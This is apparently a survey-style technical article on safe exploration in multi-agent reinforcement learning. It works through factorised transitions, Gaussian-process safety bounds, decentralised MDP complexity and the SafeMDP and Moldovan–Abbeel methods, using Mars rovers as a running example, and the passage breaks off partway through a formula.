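# Safe exploration by several agents with factorised transitions and a shared unknown reward

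## What it means for several agents to explore safely

Safe exploration is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) improves by trying actions and observing the reward that follows. Trial and error works well when errors do little harm. But an agent that controls a machine that can break, or acts near people it could hurt, has to learn about its surroundings without causing damage or injury. Having several agents in the same place makes this harder, since each is a potential hazard to the others.

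Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh (2020), in *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes*, illustrate the problem with three rovers on Mars that have no map of the terrain. Low ground is dangerous because a rover that drives into a deep hollow may never get out. Two rovers in the same place collide, even on safe ground. The rovers do not communicate, which saves energy and avoids delays, and they all move at the same time.

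### States, actions and rewards

Such a situation is usually described as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. For a single rover, the state is its position, and an action is a move north, south, east or west. The transition probability $P(s'|s,a)$ is the chance of ending up at $s'$ after taking action $a$ at $s$. Because wheels slip, a move north ends only roughly one step north. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the rover got there. In the case considered here, each rover's next position depends only on its own position and move.

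The reward $r(s)$ is a number attached to a position, here the altitude measured on some scale. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count: a reward that arrives $k$ steps later than another has $\gamma^k$ times its weight. The Q-value of an action is then the total discounted reward that a rover can expect if it takes that action now and chooses as well as possible afterwards:

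$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. A rover that stays on a plain worth 1 per step collects a total discounted reward of $1/(1-0.9)=10$. A rover that first crosses a hollow worth −3, then drives for ever on a ridge worth 2 per step, collects $-3+0.9\times 20=15$. A rover that compares Q-values will therefore cross the hollow. But if ground worth less than 0 traps rovers, and the transition probabilities leave this out, the rover will never reach the ridge or collect the 15. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) start from this defect in classical learners, which accept any short-term loss for a large enough long-term gain.

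Safety therefore needs a rule that holds no matter how much reward breaking it would bring. A state is individually safe if its reward is at least some threshold $h$, and the rover may enter only individually safe states. Certain combinations of positions, such as two rovers in one spot, are also forbidden, regardless of reward.

### Safe throughout, or safe in the end

Kushwaha and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as maximising reward while satisfying the constraints during both training and deployment. A good many methods are much better at the latter. One common technique charges the learner a penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of cost (say, one unit per step spent in a hollow) and adjusts the penalty as it goes:

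$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\alpha\,(J_c-d),$$

where $J_c$ is the policy's expected cost, $d$ the permitted cost and $\alpha$ a step size. The penalty rises only when the cost exceeds the limit. Unless somebody sets it high at the outset, the rover therefore drives into hollows until the price has gone up enough to stop it. The final policy may be blameless, which is fine if the training took place in a simulator and no use at all if it took place on Mars.

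Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, state the asymmetry between reward and safety precisely. Their learner's regret is the total reward it lost across episodes by not yet knowing the best policy, so a poor early episode is tolerable if later ones are good. The safety condition, however, must hold in every episode, so later safe episodes can't make up for an earlier violation.

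Even that condition limits only an expected total within an episode. A stricter kind of constraint applies at every time step, and Kushwaha and colleagues judge it significantly harder to satisfy because the agent may never exceed the limit, even by chance. The rovers' threshold is of this stricter kind, although one can prove only that they respect it with high probability.

Researchers disagree about how to measure safety during learning. Achiam and Amodei proposed the average cost over the whole of training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) objects that an average hides severity, and adds a measure of how many unsafe steps occur in a row. If two rovers each spend ten steps out of a thousand in unsafe places, both have an average cost of 0.01, though one may have clipped the edge of ten hollows and the other sat in a single hollow for ten steps. Both measures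 count unsafe steps only after they happen, which is too late for a rover that cannot climb out.

### Why something must be known beforehand

A rover with no prior knowledge cannot tell whether a spot it has not visited is safe. Even if all its readings so far were fine, they are consistent with both a terrain that has a pit at that spot and one that does not. Any rule that lets the rover go there is therefore wrong on the terrain with the pit. The same is true of the ground under the rover before it takes its first reading.

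This is why Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration hopeless unless the agent starts somewhere safe, and impossible if the safety function can vary arbitrarily. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, reach the same conclusion about a closely related problem, tuning the settings of a running machine, where no algorithm can succeed without additional assumptions. The prior knowledge can take different forms. Wendl and colleagues start with a cautious policy obtained from old data or a simulator. The rovers start with a safe seed, a set of states that someone has vouched for, and an assumption that the terrain is smooth.

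The simpler way to make "smooth" precise is Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$ if

$$|r(s)-r(s')|\le L\,d(s,s')$$

for any two states, where $d$ is the distance between them. For altitude, $L$ is the steepest slope anywhere on the map. If a rover stands 1 unit above the threshold and $L=2$, then nothing within half a unit of distance lies below the threshold, and it can say so without having looked.

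The other assumption takes longer to explain. A kernel $k(s,s')$ is a function that measures how similar two states are. The squared-exponential kernel, for example, is

$$k(s,s')=\exp\left(-\frac{d(s,s')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale $\ell$ is, informally, how far one has to travel before the function can change much. Now build a terrain by adding up bumps of this shape, $r(s)=\sum_i c_i\,k(s,x_i)$, with heights $c_i$ (negative ones are dents) and centres $x_i$. Its kernel norm is

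$$\|r\|_k=\sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j c_i c_j\,k(x_i,x_j)}.$$

*Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) extends the definition from finite sums to their limits and explains that choosing a kernel means choosing how smooth the admissible functions are. Among the functions a kernel allows, the norm grows with a function's size and roughness; *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) states that a function gets smoother as its norm falls. A bound on the kernel norm therefore jointly limits how high the terrain can be and how abruptly it can vary.

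What such a budget buys can be worked out from an inequality used by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. If the norm is at most $B$, the values at two states differ by at most

$$B\sqrt{k(s,s)+k(s',s')-2k(s,s')}.$$

With length scale 1, this comes to $0.30B$ at distance 0.3 and $0.89B$ at distance 1. A terrain that falls from 1 to −1 within a distance of 0.3 must therefore have a norm of at least 6.7, while the same fall over a distance of 1 is possible with a norm of 2.3. A bound of $B=3$ rules out the steeper fall but allows the gentler one.

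### Judging a place that no rover has visited

Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is Lipschitz continuous and has a bounded norm, and they model it with a Gaussian process (GP). A GP is a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution (Rasmussen and Williams, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, 2006, chapter *Regression*). For the rovers, each random variable is the unknown altitude at one position. The kernel gives the covariance between any two altitudes, which is high for nearby positions and close to zero for distant ones.

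A rover has taken readings $\mathbf{y}_t$ at $t$ places, each with Gaussian noise of variance $\eta^2$. Let $\mathbf{K}_t$ be the matrix of kernel values between those places, and $\mathbf{k}_t(s)$ the list of kernel values between them and a new place $s$. If the prior mean is zero, then given the readings the altitude at $s$ has mean and variance

$$\mu_t(s)=\mathbf{k}_t(s)^\top(\mathbf{K}_t+\eta^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}_t,$$

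$$\sigma_t^2(s)=k(s,s)-\mathbf{k}_t(s)^\top(\mathbf{K}_t+\eta^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(s).$$

The mean is a weighted combination of the readings. The variance starts at its prior value $k(s,s)$ and shrinks by an amount that depends on where the rover measured, not on the readings themselves. The lower and upper confidence bounds are $\mu_t(s)-\beta\sigma_t(s)$ and $\mu_t(s)+\beta\sigma_t(s)$, where $\beta$ is a multiplier someone has to choose. If the lower bound is at least $h$, the rover treats the place as individually safe.

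Take the squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1, prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.01, and let the rover have a single reading of 1 at its starting place. At distance $d$ the matrices collapse to single numbers: the mean is $k/1.01$ and the variance is $1-k^2/1.01$, with $k=e^{-d^2/2}$. For $\beta=2$ and $h=0$:

| Distance from the reading | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound | May the rover enter? |
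|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 1.19 | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 1.56 | yes |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.99 | 2.20 | no |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.99 | 2.01 | no |

In the row for distance 1, the best guess is 0.60, well above the threshold, but the rover still has to stay away because the guess is too uncertain. The permitted range ends at about 0.46. If the rover now drives to distance 0.4 and reads 1 again, the same formulas give a new limit of about 0.97. Safe exploration extends the permitted range by measuring near its edge.

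All this depends on $\beta$. If the terrain were a random draw from the GP, the true altitude at any one place would lie within two standard deviations of the mean about 95% of the time, and below the lower bound about 2.3% of the time. Over fifty places, if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one altitude falling below the bound would be 68%, and although not every such miss would be a pit, some could be. Turchetta and colleagues fix $\beta=2$ in their experiments and acknowledge that this aims at safety per iteration, not jointly over the whole run. Fiedler and colleagues write that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt-type algorithms, a widely used family of safe tuning methods, replaced the value that the proofs require with a constant such as 2, and so lost the guarantee.

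A valid $\beta$ has to reflect the kernel norm. In the formula that Tokmak and colleagues use, $\beta$ equals the norm bound $B$ plus a term that depends on the measurements and the allowed failure probability. In the earlier example of terrain with a pit of −1 at distance 0.3, the norm is at least 6.7. The rover's first reading is 1 and the table gives a lower bound of 0.33 at the pit, so the rover drives in. With $\beta=6.7$, the lower bound there would have been −1.13 and the rover would have stopped, but it would have been allowed to move only 0.11 from its starting place instead of 0.46.

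The value of $B$ is mostly a guess. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer paper behind Fiedler and colleagues' abstract, reports no practically relevant case in which anyone has turned realistic prior knowledge into a numerical bound on the norm. A Lipschitz constant is easier to defend, since physics or a good simulation can supply one, and Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety on only that constant and a bound on the noise. Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate the norm from the data. Their proof assumes that the true function's norm behaves like another draw from the same distribution as the norms of randomly generated functions that fit the readings. This may well be better than a guess, but it is still an assumption about the unknown norm.

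### What is unknown, and to whom

The term "unknown environment" can cover four different unknowns: the reward, the safety function, the dynamics (the transition probabilities) and the other agents' policies. Methods differ greatly in which of these they treat as unknown. Turchetta and colleagues consider a single rover that knows the dynamics but not the safety function. Wendl and colleagues' agent has to learn the dynamics.

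In the three-rover problem, the dynamics, the threshold, the starting positions and the forbidden combinations of positions are known. At each step, every rover sees where all the others are and what they just did. The reward and the other rovers' policies are unknown. A place is individually safe if its reward is high enough, so a single rover has no separate safety function to learn.

This double use of altitude lets the rover learn about both reward and danger from one noisy reading. However, the model cannot represent a crater floor that is worth visiting for its valuable rock but impossible to leave. Wendl and colleagues keep reward and cost separate for a related reason, so that an agent cannot earn a high score through harmful behaviour.

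The other rovers' policies are a different kind of unknown, because surveying the ground does not reveal them. Two rovers that are two steps apart on flat, safe, fully mapped ground may both step onto the spot between them, since they move at the same moment and neither can wait to see what the other does. A central controller could prevent this, but it would have to choose among all combinations of moves. With four moves each, there are 64 combinations for three rovers and over a million for ten. Without a controller, each rover has to predict which moves the others will choose. It does not have to predict anything else about them, because it knows the dynamics and its own move does not affect another rover's next position.

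## 2003 to 2015: models of teams whose members move independently

Planning for a team is much easier if one robot's move doesn't affect where another robot ends up. Researchers have worked with this assumption since 2003. In their models, the terrain and the reward are known in advance, so the robots have nothing to explore. Later work on safe exploration adopted these models and inherited the problem that the robots can't always make decisions separately, even though their movements don't affect each other.

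### Who sees what

*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) uses the example of two robots on a grid that have to meet as soon as possible. A robot that tries to move to a neighbouring cell sometimes stays where it is. The state is the pair of positions, and the difficulty of planning depends on how much of that pair each robot can see.

In a multi-agent MDP (MMDP), every robot sees the whole state. *A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning* (Petrik and Zilberstein, 2009) describes an MMDP as essentially an ordinary MDP with a factored action set, so each action lists one move per robot.

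In a decentralised MDP (Dec-MDP), the robots' combined observations determine the state, but a single robot's observation need not. The meeting problem is a Dec-MDP if each robot observes only its own position. In a decentralised partially observable MDP (Dec-POMDP), even the combined observations may not determine the full state. The meeting problem becomes a Dec-POMDP if the state includes rough ground that hampers the robots and that neither can sense.

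The robots in a decentralised model may agree on a plan beforehand, but each must then act on its own observations. The team receives one reward, $R(s,a_1,a_2,s')$, for what its members do together. Each Mars rover, by contrast, receives the altitude of its own position as its reward and sees where the others are, so the rovers form an MMDP as far as observation goes.

### The product formula

Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2003), in *Transition-Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, identified the class of Dec-MDPs in which the agents move independently. For $n$ agents, the assumption is that the joint transition probability is a product:

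$$P(s'|s,a)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_i(s_i'|s_i,a_i),$$

where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s own part of the state and $a_i$ its own action. This is what "factorised transitions" means.

Goldman and Zilberstein's definition requires the probability of robot 1's next position to stay the same even when robot 2's next position is known. A gust of wind that blows both robots off course breaks this assumption even if the robots never touch, because learning that one has slipped makes it more likely that the other has too. In Goldman and Zilberstein's own counterexample, two rovers push an obstacle from opposite sides, so whether either rover advances depends on what the other is doing.

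Where the assumption holds, it greatly reduces the space needed to store the transition model. Three robots, each with 100 cells and 4 actions, have $100^3=10^6$ joint states and $4^3=64$ joint actions, so a full table of joint transition probabilities has $10^6\times 64\times 10^6=6.4\times 10^{13}$ entries. If each robot has its own table, the three tables have $3\times 100\times 4\times 100=120{,}000$ entries in total. At 8 bytes per entry, the joint table takes 512 terabytes, while the separate tables take slightly less than one megabyte. Adding a fourth robot makes the joint table 40,000 times larger but adds only 40,000 entries to the separate tables.

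If a robot can reach at most five cells in one step, storing only the nonzero entries shrinks the joint table to 8 billion entries and the separate tables to a total of 6,000.

### What still ties the robots together

The product formula describes only how the robots move. If the team's reward is also a sum of one term per robot, and each robot knows its own position, the problem splits into separate MDPs that the robots can solve individually. The three Mars rovers' problem would split this way if they knew the altitudes and were allowed to share a cell. With 100 cells, the ban on sharing rules out only 29,800 of the million joint states, about 3%, but it prevents the split because no rover can tell from its own position alone whether the team is in one of those states.

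For two robots that cannot see each other, Petrik and Zilberstein's method puts the coupling into a single term. Let the vector $x$ list the probability that robot 1 is in a given cell and takes a given action at a given time, and let $y$ do the same for robot 2. Because the robots move independently and neither reacts to the other, the probability of any combination is a product, and the expected reward of the team is

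$$r_1^\top x+r_2^\top y+x^\top C\,y.$$

The vectors $r_1$ and $r_2$ hold the rewards each robot earns by itself, and the matrix $C$ holds the bonuses and penalties for combinations. If $C$ is zero, the robots can plan separately. If $C$ is not zero but robot 2's plan is fixed, robot 1 again faces an ordinary MDP.

This suggests improving the two plans in turn, but that can get stuck. Suppose meeting at place A is worth 10, meeting at place B is worth 6, and a missed meeting is worth nothing. If both robots plan to go to B, neither gains by changing its plan alone, so they never switch to A.

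Robots are also coupled if they can see each other. If robot 1 turns aside whenever robot 2 approaches, its position depends on robot 2's, even though the transition probabilities still factorise. The formula with $x$ and $y$ then no longer applies. Scharpff, Roijers and colleagues (2015) point out in *Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions* that the best action for each agent now depends on the full state, and that the optimal value is not in general a sum of local values.

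A planner that maximises expected reward will risk a collision for a large enough gain, so safety requires banning collisions, not just penalising them in $C$. A rover that compares Q-values crosses the hollow to reach the ridge for the same reason.

### How much easier planning becomes

Goldman and Zilberstein worked out how hard it is to find the best joint plan over a finite number of steps. Their results use three complexity classes. Algorithms can solve P-complete problems in time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. A computer can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, but nobody knows how to find one that fast. Researchers generally believe that solving NEXP-complete problems optimally takes doubly exponential time, as Goldman and Zilberstein (2008) note in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*.

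| Model | Further assumptions | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Dec-MDP or Dec-POMDP | none | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP | the team has a goal and pays for each action | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP | independent transitions and observations, any team reward | NP-complete |
| Dec-MDP | independent transitions and observations, one joint goal, equal cost for every action except waiting at the goal | P-complete |
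| Dec-POMDP | independent transitions and observations | open in 2004 |
| MMDP | every agent sees the whole state | P-complete |

A team has independent observations if what each robot senses depends only on that robot's own previous position, action and new position. This condition fails if one rover switches on a lamp that changes what its neighbour can see.

The complexity drops from NEXP to NP because each robot has so little to remember. In a general Dec-MDP, a robot's past observations may contain clues about its partner, so its plan has to specify a move for every sequence of observations. With 100 possible readings and ten steps, there can be $100^{10}=10^{20}$ sequences. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that if transitions and observations are both independent, each robot knows its own position with certainty and its earlier positions add nothing useful. Its plan then needs only one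 move for each cell and time step, 1,000 in all. A computer can evaluate such a plan quickly, but the problem remains hard because there are $4^{1000}$ possible plans.

If the two robots have only one possible meeting place and every move carries the same penalty, no search is needed, because each robot should get there as fast as it can. With several possible meeting places, this works only if a robot already on its way to one never does better by switching to another.

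The last row of the table is less favourable than it looks, because "polynomial" there means polynomial in the size of the joint model, which has a million states for three rovers and $10^{20}$ for ten. The Mars rovers belong in this row if we assume a known reward and a common plan. The NP result does not cover them, because they see one another and their observations are therefore not independent.

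### Using the structure

In *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (2004), the journal version of their work, Becker and colleagues presented what was, to their knowledge, the first algorithm to solve a non-trivial subclass of Dec-MDPs optimally. Their coverage set algorithm builds the joint reward into each agent's MDP, computes the best response to every policy the other agent might follow, and picks the best pair. Keeping all these candidate policies takes a lot of time and memory. Petrik and Zilberstein report that their reformulation is several orders of magnitude faster than the earlier algorithms, but the version available in 2012 could handle only two agents.

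Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec (2012), in *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search*, went beyond two. They first strengthened the result about memory. Goldman and Zilberstein had shown that a robot can ignore its history if its partners ignore theirs, and the new proof covers partners with any policy at all. The planner can therefore work with one probability for each joint state, which Dibangoye and colleagues call the state occupancy:

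$$\eta_{t+1}(s')=\sum_s P(s'|s,\sigma_t(s))\,\eta_t(s).$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the rule that gives each robot a move for each of its own cells at time $t$. Once the planner has chosen a rule, the next occupancy is certain, although the robots' actual moves remain random. Planning therefore becomes a search for a good sequence of occupancies.

The search keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best achievable value. The upper bound starts as the value the team would obtain if every robot saw everything, which no team with less information can beat. The lower bound is the value of an actual plan, initially a random one. The search repeatedly runs forward from the start, chooses the rule that looks best under the upper bound, and updates both bounds until they nearly meet.

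Even one step of this takes a lot of computation if done naively. On a 3 × 3 grid with five actions, two robots have $5^{18}$ joint rules to choose from, or nearly four trillion. Dibangoye and colleagues avoid listing them by treating the choice as a constraint optimisation problem, with one variable for each robot and cell. Their program took 0.13 seconds on the five-step meeting problem on that grid, against 4.4 seconds for the fastest competitor and about ten minutes for two others. Some of these timings come from different machines, so small differences mean little, but hardware does not explain a factor of several thousand. On an 8 × 8 grid, the program planned 100 steps in 215 seconds.

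The test with more agents used randomly generated problems based on a recycling robot with only a few states. Solving a problem with six agents and ten steps took about 5,000 seconds. With ten agents, it took about 40,000 seconds (eleven hours) on a more powerful computer. Independent movement made exact solutions possible at this size, but they still required a lot of computation.

Scharpff and colleagues used a different approach, which relies on agents interacting only rarely. Their agents are road maintenance contractors. Each has its own tasks, which may overrun, and they pay a joint fine if work on nearby roads disrupts traffic. All of them see the full state, so the problem is an MMDP with factorised transitions.

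The reward of a completed history splits into local parts, although the optimal value does not. Once all states and actions are fixed, the total is a sum of private rewards and fines, each involving only a few contractors. Scharpff and colleagues store these terms in one graph per agent, which they call a conditional return graph. If a contractor's reward changes only when a neighbour works on one road, the graph has one branch for that job and another for everything else the neighbour might do. A graph's size grows exponentially with the number of partners in the largest interaction, not with the total number of agents.

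The graphs also provide bounds on the team's future reward. The sum of the agents' best possible future rewards is an upper bound for any joint plan, and the sum of their worst is a lower bound. If one joint action guarantees at least 13 and another can yield at most 12.5, the search drops the second. When two contractors have finished all the jobs that could interfere with each other, the algorithm plans for them separately from then on.

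On problems with two to four agents and a 30-minute limit, the new algorithm failed on 3.4% of the instances that the previous best method could solve, while the previous method failed on 63.9% of the instances that the new algorithm could solve. In another test, with a favourable pattern of interactions, the new algorithm solved about a quarter of the ten-agent problems with four steps. Earlier methods had handled at most five agents.

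Rovers would gain less from this because two rovers can meet again as long as they keep driving, whereas a contractor does each job once, so possible conflicts disappear for good. With $h$ steps left, two rovers are certain not to meet only if they are more than $2h$ steps apart.

Scharpff and colleagues also compared the best plans for contractors who see everything with the best plans for contractors who see only their own state. The plans had equal value in about half of the random two-agent problems. In problems built so that a delay caused disruption unless the other contractor reacted, the loss in value from seeing only one's own state averaged about 33% and reached 75%. Collision avoidance looks more like these problems, since a rover that slips may end up in its neighbour's path.

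### When independence holds only roughly

Real robots do affect each other's movement. Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs*, introduced a measure of how much, which they call δ-transition dependence. Hold one agent's state and action fixed, vary everything about the other agents, and compare the resulting distributions of the first agent's next state. The distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is the total variation,

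$$\tfrac12\sum_{s_i'}|p(s_i')-q(s_i')|,$$

and the system is δ-dependent if this distance never exceeds $\delta$ for any agent. Factorised transitions are the case $\delta=0$. If a rover advances with probability 0.9 when alone and 0.7 when another rover stands beside it, and otherwise stays put, the distance is 0.2.

For $m$ agents, Sahabandu and colleagues prove that replacing the true system with a factorised one changes the long-run average reward of any policy by at most

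$$2\bar\lambda m\delta\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min}),$$

where $\bar\lambda$ measures how sensitive the system's long-run behaviour is to small changes in the transition probabilities. With three rovers, $\bar\lambda=5$ and $\delta=0.01$, the error is at most 30% of the gap between the highest and lowest reward.

However, $\delta$ describes the worst case. If two rovers physically cannot occupy the same cell, a rover's chance of entering a cell falls from 0.9 to zero when another is parked there, so $\delta$ is at least 0.9 even if the rovers never affect each other elsewhere. The bound is then 27 times the whole range of rewards, which makes it useless. A modeller can keep $\delta$ at zero by letting both rovers enter the cell in the model and marking the resulting state as forbidden, which is how the rover problem treats collisions. This is reasonable as long as the plan avoids such states, because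 how the rovers would move after a crash then doesn't matter.

Two other assumptions are a poor fit for the rovers. The bound requires that the system can eventually get from any state to any other under every fixed policy, which rules out hollows that a rover can't leave. The planning algorithm's guarantee also requires that an additional agent's contribution never lowers the reward, which rules out penalties for crowding.

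In simulations with up to four robots on a grid, the algorithm obtained between 91% and 100% of the optimal reward. With two robots on a 10 × 10 grid, it matched the optimum in 57 seconds, while the exact method took 451 seconds. It also came very close to the optimum in a patrolling problem, but the interference there was mild, reducing a unit's chance of reaching its chosen location from 0.9 to 0.81 if another unit chose the same one. Sahabandu and colleagues did not vary the strength of the interference, so the tests don't show how quickly performance declines as δ grows.

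All these planners need the reward as an input. Given the altitudes, they can work out whether a detour is worthwhile and how likely two rovers are to collide, but they cannot tell whether an unmeasured cell is safe to enter. Some learning methods start without knowing where agents interfere and identify those states from experience. Scharpff and colleagues object that such methods do not guarantee the quality of the solution until they have identified all of these states. The objection is more serious for rovers, because they may discover a dangerous state by colliding.

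## 2012 to 2019: how one agent explores without irreversible mistakes

While the team planners assumed known terrain, other researchers in roughly the same years studied how a single robot can explore unknown terrain. Many learning algorithms came with proofs that they explore efficiently, but the proofs nearly always assumed that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can reach any state from any other under a suitable policy. The agent can then recover from any mistake, so an algorithm can simply favour states it has rarely visited.

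Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most physical systems violate this assumption. For example, a helicopter cannot take off again after a crash. They keep existing exploration algorithms but restrict them to policies that preserve a good chance of returning to the starting state.

### The chance of getting home

Suppose a rover leaves its home state $s_0$ and follows an outbound policy $\pi_o$ until its operators recall it. It then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. Moldovan and Abbeel call the outbound policy δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

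$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[\Pr(\text{the rover gets back to } s_0 \mid \pi_o,\pi_r,P)\right]\ge\delta.$$

$P$ stands for the transition probabilities, which are uncertain. The expectation averages over all possible $P$, weighted by their probability under the rover's belief. In the model, the rover has a $1-\gamma$ chance of being recalled at each step, so with $\gamma=0.999$ it is out for about 1,000 steps on average.

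A single return policy has to work for all the possible terrains. Suppose a rover is in a hollow with two exits, one leading home and the other into a deeper pit, and does not know which is which. A way home exists in either case, but the rover has only an even chance of picking it. Moldovan and Abbeel use an example of this kind to reject the weaker requirement that a way home exist.

Planning with average transition probabilities doesn't work either. In their grid worlds, each square has a height from 1 to 5, and the rover can drive down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time. Suppose the only route home crosses an unseen square that is too high in one of five equally likely cases. The chance of getting home is then 0.8. A planner that averages the five cases models the square as letting the rover pass on 80% of its attempts. The rover could then keep trying until it got through,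 so the planner calculates the chance of return as 1.

The definition applies to policies, and a list of forbidden states cannot replace it. Moldovan and Abbeel show this with an example in which two policies begin with the same action in the same state. One is safe at level 0.8, while the other is certain to end in a state with no way out, so the shared state is neither safe nor unsafe in itself.

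Safety also depends on the number of visits. Suppose a rover falls off a narrow ledge with probability 0.02 each time it crosses. It survives one round trip with probability $0.98^2 \approx 0.96$, and ten round trips with probability $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$. A safety level of 0.8 therefore allows one round trip but not ten, even though the rover visits the same places.

### A stricter condition that a computer can check

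Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether δ-safe policies exist is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems in the table of planning models. Their proof encodes the NP-complete problem 3SAT as a rover's trip home through a series of gates with three doors each. Each door is open or shut depending on the value of a true-or-false variable, and the same variable may open a door at one gate and shut a door at another. The rover has some chance of getting home only if some assignment of values opens at least one door at every gate, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is 3SAT. Even distinguishing a small chance of return from no chance can therefore be intractable.

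They replace the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently. It uses the average transition probabilities $\bar P$ after all, but adds a penalty for not knowing the true ones:

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}_P\left[\min\left(0,\;P(s'|s,a)-\bar P(s'|s,a)\right)\right].$$

If the rover knows exactly what an action does, the penalty is zero. For the climb that always works with probability 0.8 and otherwise never works, it comes to $-2\times 0.8\times 0.2=-0.32$ per attempt. The estimate $v$ of the chance of return then satisfies

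$$v=-0.32+0.8\times 1+0.2\,v,$$

which gives $v=0.6$. The true chance is 0.8, so the estimate errs on the safe side and doubles the risk of failure from 0.2 to 0.4. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in their grid worlds. Every policy that passes the stricter test is δ-safe, but some δ-safe policies fail it, so the rover may explore less than it safely could.

The planner first solves an ordinary MDP to find the best way home from every state. It then looks for the outbound policy with the most expected new information, subject to the limit on risk. The rover takes one step and updates its beliefs from what it observes, and then the planner starts again.

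Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20 m squares. They measured exploration by how much the entropy (total uncertainty) of the height map fell.

| Safety level δ | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| 0 (no safety rule) | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

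The rover without a safety rule soon got stuck in a crater, so even on the most cautious setting, a rover with the rule learned more than twice as much. Among the three safety levels, more safety meant less exploration, but having no rule was worst for both. Averaging the transition probabilities without the penalty did as badly as having no rule, even at a nominal safety level of 0.98. A level of 1 was unattainable because the rover could not explore this terrain without some risk.

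### SafeMDP: certify, travel, measure

Turchetta and colleagues considered this approach too computationally demanding, even for small state spaces. Their 2016 algorithm, SafeMDP, uses a more restrictive model. Each move has exactly one outcome, which the rover knows beforehand, so driving east always takes it one cell east. The only unknown is a safety value $r(s)$, which must be at least $h$. SafeMDP aims to map all the ground the rover can safely reach, rather than to collect a reward.

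These assumptions let SafeMDP classify states as safe despite the 2012 counter-example. The ledge was a problem because every crossing carried a new risk. When moves are deterministic, a cell whose safety value is high enough is safe on every visit. The rover may be unsure whether a cell is safe, but the answer is fixed, so more readings can reduce the uncertainty. Getting home is also simpler, since the rover only needs a route through cells it already knows to be safe. It never has to rely on a combination of unseen squares, which made the general problem so hard.

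The argument does not apply unchanged to the three Mars rovers. If wheels slip, a cell beside a pit may be safe to stand on but not to drive away from. A second rover parked in a narrow pass also blocks the way back from cells behind the pass, although the ground has not changed.

SafeMDP works in rounds. In round $t$ it starts from the cells that it accepted in the previous round, $\hat S_{t-1}$, which at the very beginning are the safe seed. It certifies every cell that the lower confidence bound $l_t$ and the Lipschitz constant $L$ can vouch for:

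$$S_t=\{s:\; l_t(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h\ \text{ for some } s'\in\hat S_{t-1}\}.$$

The algorithm keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound it has computed for each cell, so a certified cell stays certified.

In one example, cells lie 1 m apart on a line, with $L=1$ per metre, $h=0$ and cell 0 as the safe seed. After a reading, the lower bound at cell 0 is 2.5. Cell 1 then has a value of at least 1.5 and cell 2 at least 0.5, so SafeMDP certifies both. The lower bound for cell 3 is −0.5, which is below the threshold.

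A certificate covers only the ground in the cell itself. To accept a cell, SafeMDP also requires that the rover can reach it in one move from $\hat S_{t-1}$ and can return to $\hat S_{t-1}$ through certified cells. The second condition is called returnability. Cell 1 meets both conditions in round 1. Cell 2 is two moves from cell 0, so SafeMDP cannot accept it until round 2, when cell 1 is in the accepted set.

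Now suppose the rover can drive down a drop from cell 1 to cell 2 but not back up. Cell 2 is still certified, since its safety value is at least 0.5. But SafeMDP never accepts cell 2, or any cell beyond it on the line, because the rover could not return. If a longer route through certified cells led from cell 2 back to cell 1, SafeMDP could accept cell 2 and consider the cells beyond it.

The next step is to decide where to measure. SafeMDP considers only expanders: accepted cells where a good reading could lead to new certificates. Cell $s$ is an expander if

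$$u_t(s)-L\,d(s,s')\ge h$$

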